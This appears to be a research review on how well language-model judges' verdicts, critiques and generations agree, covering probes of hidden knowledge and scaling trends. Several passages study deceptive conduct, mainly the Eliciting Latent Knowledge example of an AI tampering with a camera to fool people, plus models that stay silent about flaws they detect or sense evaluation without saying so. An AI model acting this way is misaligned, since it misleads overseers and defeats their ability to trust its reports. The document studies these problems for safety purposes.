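A critique and a verdict can also disagree within a single reply. In *Can LLMs in Draft-Verify-Revise Pipelines Resolve Deictic Ambiguity?* (2026), GPT-5-mini reviewed a grader's claim that an answer contained an error. It correctly reasoned that the grader was mistaken, but its verdict was that the grader was right. In another case, it wrongly rejected the grader's claim in its reasoning but gave the correct verdict. The study did not measure how often this happens.

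*From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) found that, in seven of eight settings, critiques were more consistent with verdicts when the judge gave the verdict first. The judge can then write a critique to fit its verdict, so the two may agree even when both are wrong.

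## Does a gap between spotting and explaining a flaw show hidden knowledge?

A gap between spotting and explaining a flaw is only partial evidence of hidden knowledge. A model that rejects a flawed answer but can't explain why may have noticed something it fails to express, but it may also have guessed or reacted to a feature unrelated to the flaw. Researchers who examine the internals of models find information that is missing from the outputs, although hardly any of this work covers written critiques.

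### From a verdict to a claim about knowledge

Saunders and colleagues took their positive CD gap on summaries as a sign that even large models may have relevant knowledge they "cannot or do not articulate as critiques". The inference has three steps:

1. The model correctly rejects an answer.
2. It can't produce a valid critique of that answer.
3. It therefore knows of a flaw that it doesn't state.

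The critic in the vehicle puzzle fits this pattern, since it rejected the wrong answer of 30 trucks but located the error in a division that was correct. It may have detected that trucks are not half of the vehicles and then described the error badly. But a critic that rejects many answers at random could have written the same reply.

A correct rejection can be luck, as some of the unsound rejections on *AdvancedMathBench* probably were. Asking for the verdict several times exposes random guessing, but not a stable tendency, such as rejecting answers with unusual notation. Measuring how often the judge rejects sound answers exposes both.

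### Verdicts based on style

A judge can also correctly call a summary flawed without detecting a specific flaw. Saunders and colleagues suggest that their judge may have recognised labellers by their writing styles and learned that some wrote more flawed summaries than others. A model wrote the summaries being judged, but it had learned from the labellers' summaries and could have picked up their habits.

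Suppose a model writes half of its summaries in the style of a careful labeller and half in the style of a careless one, and that 60% of the careful summaries and 20% of the careless ones are flawless. A summary picked at random is then flawless 40% of the time. If the model judges pairs of summaries by ignoring their content and always preferring the careful style, the summary it picks is flawless 50% of the time, so the GD gap is 10 points. When the same model writes critiques, it has no flaw to name, because a style is not a flaw. Choosing summaries by its critiques therefore does no better than chance, and the CD gap is also 10 points.

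The model in this example has learned which summaries tend to be flawed, but it has not identified a particular flaw, so better critique training would not help a supervisor. Researchers could test for stylistic cues by rewriting every summary in the same style and leaving the flaws in place. If the verdicts became much less accurate, the model was relying partly on style.

### Critiques that fail for other reasons

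A model that can't produce a valid critique would fail on every attempt, but most studies test only one. If a model writes a valid critique on one attempt in ten, it will fail a single-attempt test 90% of the time, but eight attempts will include at least one valid critique 57% of the time. In the 2022 experiments, using eight critiques narrowed the gap but apparently didn't close it.

The critique may also be true, but the person checking it may miss the point. This widens the gap only if the person rating the answers sees a flaw that the person checking the critiques overlooks. If one labeller overlooks the flaw in both roles, the judge gets no credit for avoiding the answer either. The risk is greater when experts decide in advance which answers are wrong and a marker compares each critique with their notes, because the marker then counts a true objection as invalid if it is missing from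 the notes.

Unequal training could also cause the gap. Saunders and colleagues trained their critics only by imitation and called for work on how much critique training could achieve. The DeepSeekMath-V2 results suggest that it can help somewhat, since the verifier wrote better analyses once its reward covered its reasons as well as its scores.

### Cannot say and will not say

The phrase "cannot or do not" covers two situations with different remedies. A model cannot state a flaw if the flaw affects its verdicts but no prompt, number of attempts or reward produces a valid critique. A model can state a flaw but does not if it gives the critique under some conditions and omits it under others. The omission need not involve an intention to deceive, because training can make silence the more likely output, for example if raters prefer agreeable feedback.

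| Change | Suggests "cannot" | Suggests "will not" | Complication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample many critiques | None is valid | Valid ones appear, but rarely | A long list of guesses also contains some valid ones |
| Give more critique training | Slow gains from many examples | Quick gains from a few examples, even on new kinds of flaw | Training may teach the model to find flaws |
| Reward true criticism more than approval | Little change | Critiques improve quickly | The new reward may also teach skills |

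To tell whether training taught a model something new or helped it express what it already knew, researchers could compare its gains on flawed answers it had rejected before training with its gains on those it had accepted. Gains mainly on the rejected answers would suggest that it had learned to express what it already detected, while equal gains on both would suggest that it had learned to find flaws. The comparison is imperfect because the flaws it already detected are probably easier to explain.

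Work on factual knowledge has produced results of this kind. In *LUMOS* (2026), worked examples in the prompt narrowed the gap between what models encoded and what they answered, but only for facts they had already encoded. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) reports that models recognise some answers they can't produce, for example when a question reverses the order in which they learned a fact. Letting the models think before answering helped most on reversed questions and rare facts, so some of what looked like missing knowledge was a failure of recall.

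A model may also leave out a problem because nobody asked about it. The models that solved contradictory tax cases usually reported the contradictions when asked separately, but that experiment can't show whether they had noticed them while solving the cases.

### Eliciting latent knowledge

The harder case is a model with information nobody can check. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates it with an imaginary AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. The system predicts what a security camera will show after each possible series of actions, then takes actions whose predicted video looks good to people. One series tampers with the camera so that it still shows the diamond after a thief has taken it. To predict that video, the system must represent the tampering somewhere in its calculations, even though the tampering isn't visible in the video.

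An obvious remedy is to train an extra part of the system, called the reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" People would supply the training answers for easy cases, where they are sure what happened. But two very different reporters would pass this training:

- The direct translator puts the system's own account of events into words that people understand.
- The human simulator works out what a person watching the video would believe and gives that as its answer.

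The direct translator and the human simulator give the same answers in the easy cases. When the tampering is good enough to fool people, the direct translator reports that the diamond was stolen, while the human simulator reports that it is safe. If people make mistakes in the training data, training favours the human simulator, because it copies those mistakes.

A critic that learns from labellers' critiques could similarly end up describing the flaws it detects or only those that a labeller would mention.

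This also means that a CD gap of zero does not rule out hidden knowledge. In the 2022 study, the model learned to judge and to critique from the same labellers, so it could miss any flaw that people miss, both in its verdicts and in its critiques. The gap would then be zero even if the model had represented the flaw internally, because the gap compares two outputs and can reveal only knowledge that affects the verdict.

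A verdict such as "bad" also needs almost no shared vocabulary, whereas a critique must describe the flaw in terms a person understands. To do that, the model has to map its model of the world onto a human's. *ARC's first technical report*, the Alignment Research Center's announcement of the 2021 work, describes learning this mapping as the core difficulty.

### What probes find

Researchers look for information behind a model's verdict by examining the numbers it computes as it reads. Each layer of a model represents every token as a long list of numbers, called a hidden state. A probe learns to predict something from those numbers, such as whether an answer is right. Researchers train the probe on cases where they know the truth and test it on new ones, without changing the model.

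In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) compared how a probe and signals visible from outside the model scored answers to about 1,700 factual questions. Three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters each wrote 1,000 answers to every question. The researchers defined a model's knowledge of a question as the share of every possible pair of one right and one wrong answer in which the right answer scores higher.

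For example, the Volvo B58 is a bus, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. When Gemma 2 9B had to name the company that makes the Volvo B58, it gave "BMW" a probability of 76%. The comparison covered two right answers and four wrong ones, which makes eight pairs:

| Score | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|
| Probability of writing the answer | 3 of 8 |
| Probability of replying "True" when asked whether the answer is correct | 5 of 8 |
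| Probe | 8 of 8 |

The probe scored 40% higher than the best outside signal, averaged over models and question types. The advantage was 57% for Gemma but only 14% for Llama, whose own true-or-false judgments captured most of what the probe detected. On 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model had not written it in 1,000 attempts.

Gekhman and colleagues rank many answers to the same question because a model that recognises a single false statement may only be uncertain about it, without knowing the right answer. Similarly, a judge can doubt a proof without having located the error.

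Their result has two weaknesses as evidence of hidden knowledge. The probe was trained on labelled questions, but the models had no similar training in giving verdicts, and such training might have narrowed the gap. The researchers also took the missing right answers from a database, while the models wrote the wrong ones, so a difference in form may have helped the probe.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking LLM-as-a-Judge*, used probes to judge whole solutions, an approach they call Representation-as-a-Judge. Llama-3-8B wrote solutions to maths and science questions, and the much larger DeepSeek-V3 scored them from 1 to 5 on qualities such as logic and fluency. Small models then classified each solution as high or low quality, either by answering a prompt or through a probe.

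In judging the logic of solutions to MATH problems, Qwen3-1.7B had an F1 of 51% when prompted and 84% with the probe. Prompting did only slightly better than calling every solution low quality, which would have scored about 45%. But in judging how informative the solutions were, Llama 3.1 8B scored 87% when prompted and 88% with the probe. Li and colleagues conclude that judging requires much less capacity than generating.

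DeepSeek-V3 supplied the quality labels, so the probes may have learned patterns in that model's labelling as well as the quality of the solutions. They also transferred poorly. Probes trained on one maths dataset and tested on the other scored between 24% and 63%, and only four of ten such tests beat the 45% that always answering "low" would score. A probe that detected a general signal of quality should have done better.

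One example in the study comes close to a CD gap. On a correct answer to a problem about ladders, the probe's scores closely matched DeepSeek-V3's. When prompted, the same small model also gave plausible scores, but its written justification raised flaws that weren't there. The researchers attribute this to the fact that writing an explanation is harder than scoring, but a single example can't establish that.

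### Information that is present but unused

A successful probe shows that a label can be predicted from the hidden states, but not that the model uses the same information. Hidden states also reflect features such as length and topic, and a probe can use any that correlate with the label, even if the model's later layers ignore them.

Some of the information that probes use to detect errors may not be hidden. In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, Li, Ma and Wang (2026) first predicted errors from everything visible outside the model, including the answer's text, its probability and its agreement with other samples, then added hidden states. They scored the predictions by AUROC, the chance that a wrong answer gets a higher error score than a right one, where 0.5 is guessing. Hidden states raised AUROC by about 0.004 when models had to recall cybersecurity identifiers and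 by about 0.039 on multiple-choice questions. On the recall task, a classifier given only the identifier reached 0.98 for Qwen's answers, so a probe of hidden states could score very well there without revealing much new information.

*Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Yuan, Su and colleagues, 2026) reports that models detect errors in their own reasoning but express confidence anyway. On maths problems, a probe on Qwen2.5-3B predicted which solutions were wrong with an AUROC of 0.95. The model's average stated confidence was 4.55 out of 5 for wrong solutions and 4.87 for right ones. Using only the first reasoning step, the probe reached 0.79, compared with 0.59 for a simple classifier given the text of that step.

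The early signal is a reason to doubt that the probe detects errors. A prediction made before the model has written a mistake can't reflect a flaw the model noticed in the text, and may only show that the problem is hard. When the researchers compared right and wrong attempts at the same problem, the difference in the probe's scores was much smaller. For Qwen2.5-3B, this difference implies that a wrong attempt gets a higher error score than a right one only about 65% of the time, assuming the scores follow a bell curve. This figure is based on 18 problems.

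Choosing among 12 solutions by the probe's scores gave only 62% accuracy, compared with 56% for a random choice and 75% for a majority vote. Steering the model away from the probe's "error" direction improved accuracy by at most four points, and blending in hidden states from correct solutions made its output incoherent. Yuan and colleagues call the signal "diagnostic, not causal", but their interventions were crude, so the failures are weak evidence that the model never uses the information.

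Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026), in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, planted wrong intermediate results in chains of arithmetic. Probes distinguished clean chains from corrupted ones with an AUROC above 0.98 on every model, but were near chance at predicting which planted errors would lead to a wrong final answer. When asked to state their confidence, the models almost always chose the extremes of the scale, and their answers were wrong about equally often at both. The models had encoded the corruption in some form and didn't express it, but the prompt asked for a confidence score, and asking directly about errors might have elicited more.

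In *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace*, Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026) give stronger evidence that a model can form a judgment that doesn't reach its verdict. They had models judge the same answer under different instructions, such as asking whether it was correct or whether it was incorrect. They then found the few directions along which the hidden states changed with the instruction, and removed those directions from a probe. Across four rewordings not used to find these directions, the AUROC of the models' own verdicts fell by 0.127 on average, while that of the corrected probe fell by only 0.024.

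Even when the models gave contradictory verdicts under the two questions, the corrected probe matched their original judgment. Adding the probe's direction to the hidden states also changed the verdict, multiplying the odds of "Yes" over "No" by about 11 per unit, while random directions had almost no effect. *From Parameters to Answers* (2026) cautions that such an effect doesn't by itself show what role the information plays. The experiments covered only yes-or-no judgments, so they don't show that a model can also hold an explanation it fails to write.

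Two other results show how loosely internal signals and outputs can be connected. In one test in *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a probe recovered the right value on 74% of the trials where the model had output a wrong one, 37 times the chance rate. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), a probe could separate test prompts from ordinary ones, but its scores didn't predict when the model would mention being tested. The models may have noticed they were being tested without saying so, or the probe may have been detecting features of test prompts that the models never treated as a sign of a test.

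### How much of the gap is unexpressed knowledge

The earlier allowance for lucky rejections on *AdvancedMathBench* gives a rough estimate of how much of the gap luck could explain. It assumes that a model rejects invalid proofs whose real error it misses as often as it rejects valid ones:

| Model | Gap between right verdicts and sound reasons | Expected from lucky rejections | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
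| GPT-5.5 | 18.2 points | 9.5 | 8.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 14.8 | 9.7 | 5.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 9.9 | 3.7 | 6.2 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 6.7 | 3.3 | 3.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2.9 | 2.3 | 0.6 |

A little under half of the gap remains on average, or about five invalid proofs in every 100. This is a generous estimate of unexpressed knowledge, since it still includes errors that the marker wrongly judged unexplained, verdicts that relied on a vague cue, and errors that the model knew about and could have explained on another attempt.

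The estimate leaves out any knowledge that didn't affect a model's verdict. The five models accepted between 27% and 62% of the invalid proofs, and some models may have registered an error internally in a proof they accepted. The probes in *An Enigma of Artificial Reason* can't show whether this happened, because they may have been detecting the model's verdict rather than knowledge of the error.

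## Do the gaps grow or shrink as models improve?

A better judge widens the gap between judging and generating, while a better generator usually narrows the gap by making fewer mistakes and ones that are harder to spot. When one model plays both roles, these effects work against each other, and studies have reported growing gaps, shrinking gaps and no trend. In OpenAI's 2022 experiments, the gaps neither grew nor shrank consistently as models got larger.

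### A better generator with the same judge

Suppose the generator's accuracy rises from 30% to 97% while the judge stays the same, accepting 90% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones, like Model A in the earlier example.

| Generator's accuracy | Best-of-2 gain | Gain from filtering | Relative gap, filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 8.4 points | 13.5 points | 19% |
| 60% | 9.6 | 13.0 | 32% |
| 90% | 3.6 | 4.2 | 42% |
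| 97% | 1.2 | 1.3 | 44% |

The absolute gains almost vanish because there is little left to improve. The relative gap, which is the share of errors that filtering removes, more than doubles, although the judge is exactly as good as before. Rejecting half of the wrong answers nearly halves the error rate when nearly all answers are right, but when most are wrong, the accepted answers are still mostly wrong.

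The true positive rate divided by the false positive rate does not depend on the generator's accuracy in this way. It measures how many times as often the judge accepts a right answer as a wrong one, and accuracy before and after filtering is enough to calculate it:

TPR / FPR = odds of a right answer after filtering / odds before filtering

Filtering raises Model A's accuracy from 60% to 73%, so its odds of a correct answer rise from 1.5 to 2.7, an odds ratio of 1.8. A judge that guesses has an odds ratio of 1.

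### Larger base models

In 2024, Song and colleagues measured the gap in 21 base models, which have not yet been trained to follow instructions, and compared them by the computation used in their initial training. Each model solved school maths problems from GSM8K, reasoned about each of its own answers and gave it a score out of 10. The filter kept answers that scored at least 8. The table shows the results for Qwen-1.5, the family with the most sizes. The last column is calculated from the accuracy and the absolute gap, with all answers treated as one pool.

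| Parameters | Answering accuracy | Absolute gap | Relative gap | TPR / FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 11.3% | 0.0 points | −0.1% | 1.00 |
| 1.8 billion | 32.8% | 1.0 | 3.1% | 1.04 |
| 4 billion | 50.2% | 2.1 | 6.9% | 1.09 |
| 7 billion | 53.2% | 1.8 | 5.5% | 1.08 |
| 14 billion | 63.9% | 1.7 | 8.0% | 1.08 |
| 32 billion | 70.3% | 1.8 | 8.4% | 1.09 |
| 72 billion | 74.6% | 2.5 | 15.0% | 1.14 |

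Song and colleagues concluded that the relative gap increases with training computation, while the absolute gap shows no such trend. They conjectured that the relative gap increases linearly with the logarithm of that computation, with a different slope for each model family.

The last column suggests that part of this rise comes from better answering. Between 4 and 32 billion parameters, the judge hardly changed, but the relative gap still grew slightly. Judging did improve with size overall, as the smallest models could not tell their right answers from their wrong ones at all and the largest were best at it. Qwen-2 and Llama 2 show the same overall improvement.

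The trend also depended on how the models judged. When the researchers used the probability of the word "Correct" as the verdict, without any reasoning, the gap at one threshold was −5.6 points for the 14-billion-parameter model and +7.4 for the 7-billion-parameter model. Reasoning before the verdict gave steadier results. The rise in the relative gap largely persisted across sampling temperatures, but it disappeared in the instruction-trained versions of Qwen-1.5 and Qwen-2.5. It did appear in the chat versions of Llama 2, though there were only three.

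### Changing the judge and the generator separately

Song and colleagues also paired different models from the Llama 2 and Qwen-2 families as generator and judge. The gap grew when they used a larger judge with the same generator, and shrank when they used a larger generator with the same judge. Having a small model check a larger one did not always help.

*Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) did this on a larger scale. Fifteen models, from the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 to GPT-4o, answered 4,444 questions in maths, general knowledge and reasoning about text. Each model made 64 attempts per question, and the models then judged samples of one another's answers. To compare how easy the generators' errors were to detect, the researchers used only questions that every generator had got wrong at least once.

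On maths, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong answers from Llama 3.1 8B but only 17% of those from Qwen3-32B. Part of this difference may be because judges accept more wrong answers from models that resemble them, and the judge and the stronger generator are both Qwen models. But nearly every judge showed the same pattern. Weak models' wrong solutions more often contained arithmetic slips, contradicted themselves or stopped without an answer. Stronger models tended to make one mistake early, such as missing a case, and then reason consistently from it.

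Models that were better at solving problems were generally better judges, but how much this helped depended on the difficulty of the problem. Zhou and colleagues defined difficulty by the average success rate of all 15 models.

- On maths problems that the models solved 40–50% of the time, judging accuracy rose in step with solving ability.
- On problems they solved 20–30% of the time, it levelled off. Qwen3-32B solved about 60% of these and Qwen2.5-72B about 40%, but both scored about 70% as judges.
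- On the easiest problems, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-32B could both solve nearly everything, yet their judging accuracy differed by about 10 points.

Harder problems mainly reduced the share of right answers that judges accepted. Judges often worked out their own solution for comparison, and on hard problems they got it wrong. In the hard group, 39% of GPT-4o's mistaken rejections contained such an error.

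Filtering is most useful for weak and mid-strength generators. On 181 fairly easy maths problems, Gemma 2 9B was 10.3 points behind Gemma 2 27B, but only 2.5 points behind when GPT-4o filtered both models' answers. Neither GPT-4o nor the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B helped the strongest generators much, so GPT-4o had little advantage there.

### Whether stronger models' errors are really harder to detect

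A judge may accept more of a stronger model's errors because it can't tell them from right answers, or because it rates everything from that model more highly. Iyengar tested the second explanation with 19 reward models on a 500-problem maths test. With a fixed threshold, 16 of the 19 accepted wrong answers from Llama 3.1 70B more often than wrong answers from Llama 3.1 8B. When Iyengar set a separate threshold for each generator, so that 90% of its right answers passed, only 9 of the 19 accepted the stronger model's errors more often, about what chance would produce.

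The scorers therefore gave higher scores to all of the stronger model's answers, right and wrong, but still separated the two about as well. A judge that outputs only yes or no has a similar built-in threshold that users can't adjust. Some of the decline that Zhou and colleagues measured may come from this, since their judges also accepted slightly more right answers from stronger generators. Such a shift, like a uniform self-preference bonus, would not affect best-of-N selection with graded scores.

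Fixed program tests can't be adjusted either. Across 17 models, Iyengar found that the share of wrong programs that passed the original HumanEval tests rose from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o.

Judges that compare two answers from the same model need no threshold. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, trained judges to pick the right answer from such pairs on difficult maths problems. They trained the judges on answers from four weaker generators, which were right 17–26% of the time, then tested them on answers from five stronger generators, which were right 42–50% of the time. They trained three models in three ways each, and all nine judges did worse on the stronger generators' answers, by 0.9 to 6.2 points.

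This drop could be due to harder errors or to unfamiliar answers. When Singh and colleagues trained the judges on the stronger generators' answers instead, eight of the nine did worse on the weaker generators' answers than on the stronger generators'. If the stronger generators' errors were simply harder, these judges should have done better on the weaker generators' answers. Instead, the judges mostly did best on the kind of answer they were trained on. Training on the stronger generators' answers improved performance on those answers by 0.3 to 7.6 points, so a trained judge needs updating as generators change.

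### Reasoning training

Lu and colleagues compared the base versions of Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 with versions given further training, including in reasoning. Answering accuracy rose by 8.2% on average for Qwen2.5 and by 35.4% for Qwen3. When the further-trained models judged their own answers, they accepted more wrong ones and verifier gain fell, but they brought larger gains than the base versions when judging other families' answers, especially for Qwen3.

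The results across families are better evidence about judging because the generators were nearly the same before and after training, whereas when a model judges itself, its answers change too. With Model A's judge, a rise in answering accuracy from 40% to 75% would by itself cut verifier gain from 14.5 to 9.4 points. But the reduced room for improvement can't explain why the models accepted a larger share of their own wrong answers. Either the remaining errors were harder to detect or the models had become more lenient towards their own work.

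Some of the improvement in answering may also have little to do with reasoning. Lu and colleagues attribute the poor scores of Llama 3's base models to unfamiliarity with the question-and-answer format, and base Qwen models may have had the same problem.

Lu and colleagues suggest that reasoning models gain little from judging their own answers because they already check them while solving the problem. As evidence, they cite phrases such as "let me check", which appeared in 96% of Qwen3's outputs and 73% of DeepSeek's, compared with 1–2% for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. If this explanation is right, a shrinking gap means that judging has become part of generating and is no longer measured separately, rather than that models have become worse at judging.

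A keyword count is crude evidence for this. The list includes "wait", which a model can write before repeating the same mistake, and a model can also check a result without using any listed phrase. The comparison covers only four model families, which differ in many other ways. Chen and colleagues (2026) found that training a model only to check its own answers improved its answering about as much as training it to answer. The resulting solutions were much shorter, which they attribute to fewer redundant or "fake" checks. If so, phrase counts overstate how much useful checking models do. A stronger test would be to prevent a reasoning model from checking its work as it solves a problem, then measure whether judging its answers afterwards brings a larger gain.

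Lu and colleagues acknowledge that their results seem to contradict the growing gaps reported in 2024. They explain the difference by noting that Song and colleagues tested older models. Older models also gained more from judging themselves in Lu's study.

Much of the conflict comes from the use of different measures. Only the relative gap rose in the 2024 study. Verifier gain corresponds to the absolute gap, which did not rise in that study either. The earlier study also found no rise in the relative gap for instruction-trained Qwen models, which are closer to the models that Lu and colleagues tested.

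### Training on answers the model has approved

A model can also change by learning from its own judgments. Song and colleagues had four Qwen-1.5 models, with 7 to 72 billion parameters, solve GSM8K problems and filter their own answers, then fine-tuned each model on the answers it accepted and repeated the process. The models became more accurate, but the gap fell to nearly zero within two or three rounds, at about the same speed for models of every size.

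This is expected if a judge usually gives the same verdict on the same answer. Model A accepts 74 of its 100 answers, 54 right and 20 wrong. If fine-tuning teaches it to produce only answers like those 74, its accuracy rises to 73%. It then accepts all its new answers, including the wrong ones, because they are the kind it accepted before, so the gap is zero. In practice, repeated verdicts vary a little and the new answers are not exact copies, so the gap can last another round or two. Verdicts based on the probability of "Correct" left almost no gap after a single round.

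Song and colleagues found signs of this in the variety of answers. Over successive rounds, a few attempts at a problem became more likely to include a right answer, but a large number became less likely to include one. The models had stopped producing some rare right answers and settled on wrong ones that they accepted. This loss did not occur when the researchers instead filtered the 7-billion-parameter model's answers with the answer key, but it did when they used the 72-billion-parameter model, a stronger but imperfect judge.

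To keep the gap open, a developer has to improve the verifier along with the generator. Shao and colleagues found that training on final answers had left models without a gap on mathematical proofs. In training DeepSeekMath-V2, they used extra computation for verification. The verifier analysed each new proof several times, and the model then checked whether the reported problems were real. Proofs with confirmed problems received a low score, and proofs in which no analysis found a real problem received full marks. They trained the next verifier on these scores. In the last two rounds, this process replaced human labelling.

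The final model wrote 32 proofs for each problem from the 2024 shortlist for the International Mathematical Olympiad and scored them itself. The proof it scored highest was significantly better than its average proof, so the model had a positive GD gap. But as with the revised proofs, the team's own verifier measured the quality, so the result partly measures how well generator and verifier agree.

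The *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (2026) says Meituan also added self-judging to its training. It describes advanced reasoning models that write good solutions but often can't assess them reliably without an answer key. When a model's progress in answering stalled, the team had it judge its own attempts for a while, and it then learned faster. The report says judging is comparatively easy and usually earns higher rewards, but a model can earn a high reward for a yes-or-no verdict by guessing, so these rewards aren't evidence of a positive gap.

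### Smaller models and solved tests

Most of these trends come from models released by 2025. Davidson and colleagues tested more recent ones, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3, each in three sizes, on facts such as sports scores and share prices. The gap was wider in the smaller versions, which developers make by distillation, or training a small model to imitate a large one. The small models lost more of their ability to produce facts than to judge them. They mostly kept the ability to accept true statements but became worse at rejecting false ones, which makes them less useful for catching errors.

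The gap on facts shrank as these models grew, whereas the relative gap on maths rose with size among the older base models. The gap on facts need not move in one direction, because it is near zero both for facts a model has barely encountered and for those it has seen often. A small gap can therefore mean that a model knows very little about the facts or that it knows them thoroughly.

A small gap is equally ambiguous on a test that models have nearly mastered. In the experiment with damaged maths solutions, the best recent judges rejected far more of the flawed solutions than o1 had. But all nine models could solve nearly all the original problems, so picking among their own answers would have improved their scores very little, however well they judged.

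To test whether models have become better at catching their own latest mistakes, a study has to use problems that each model still gets right only some of the time, and report true and false positive rates along with the gap.
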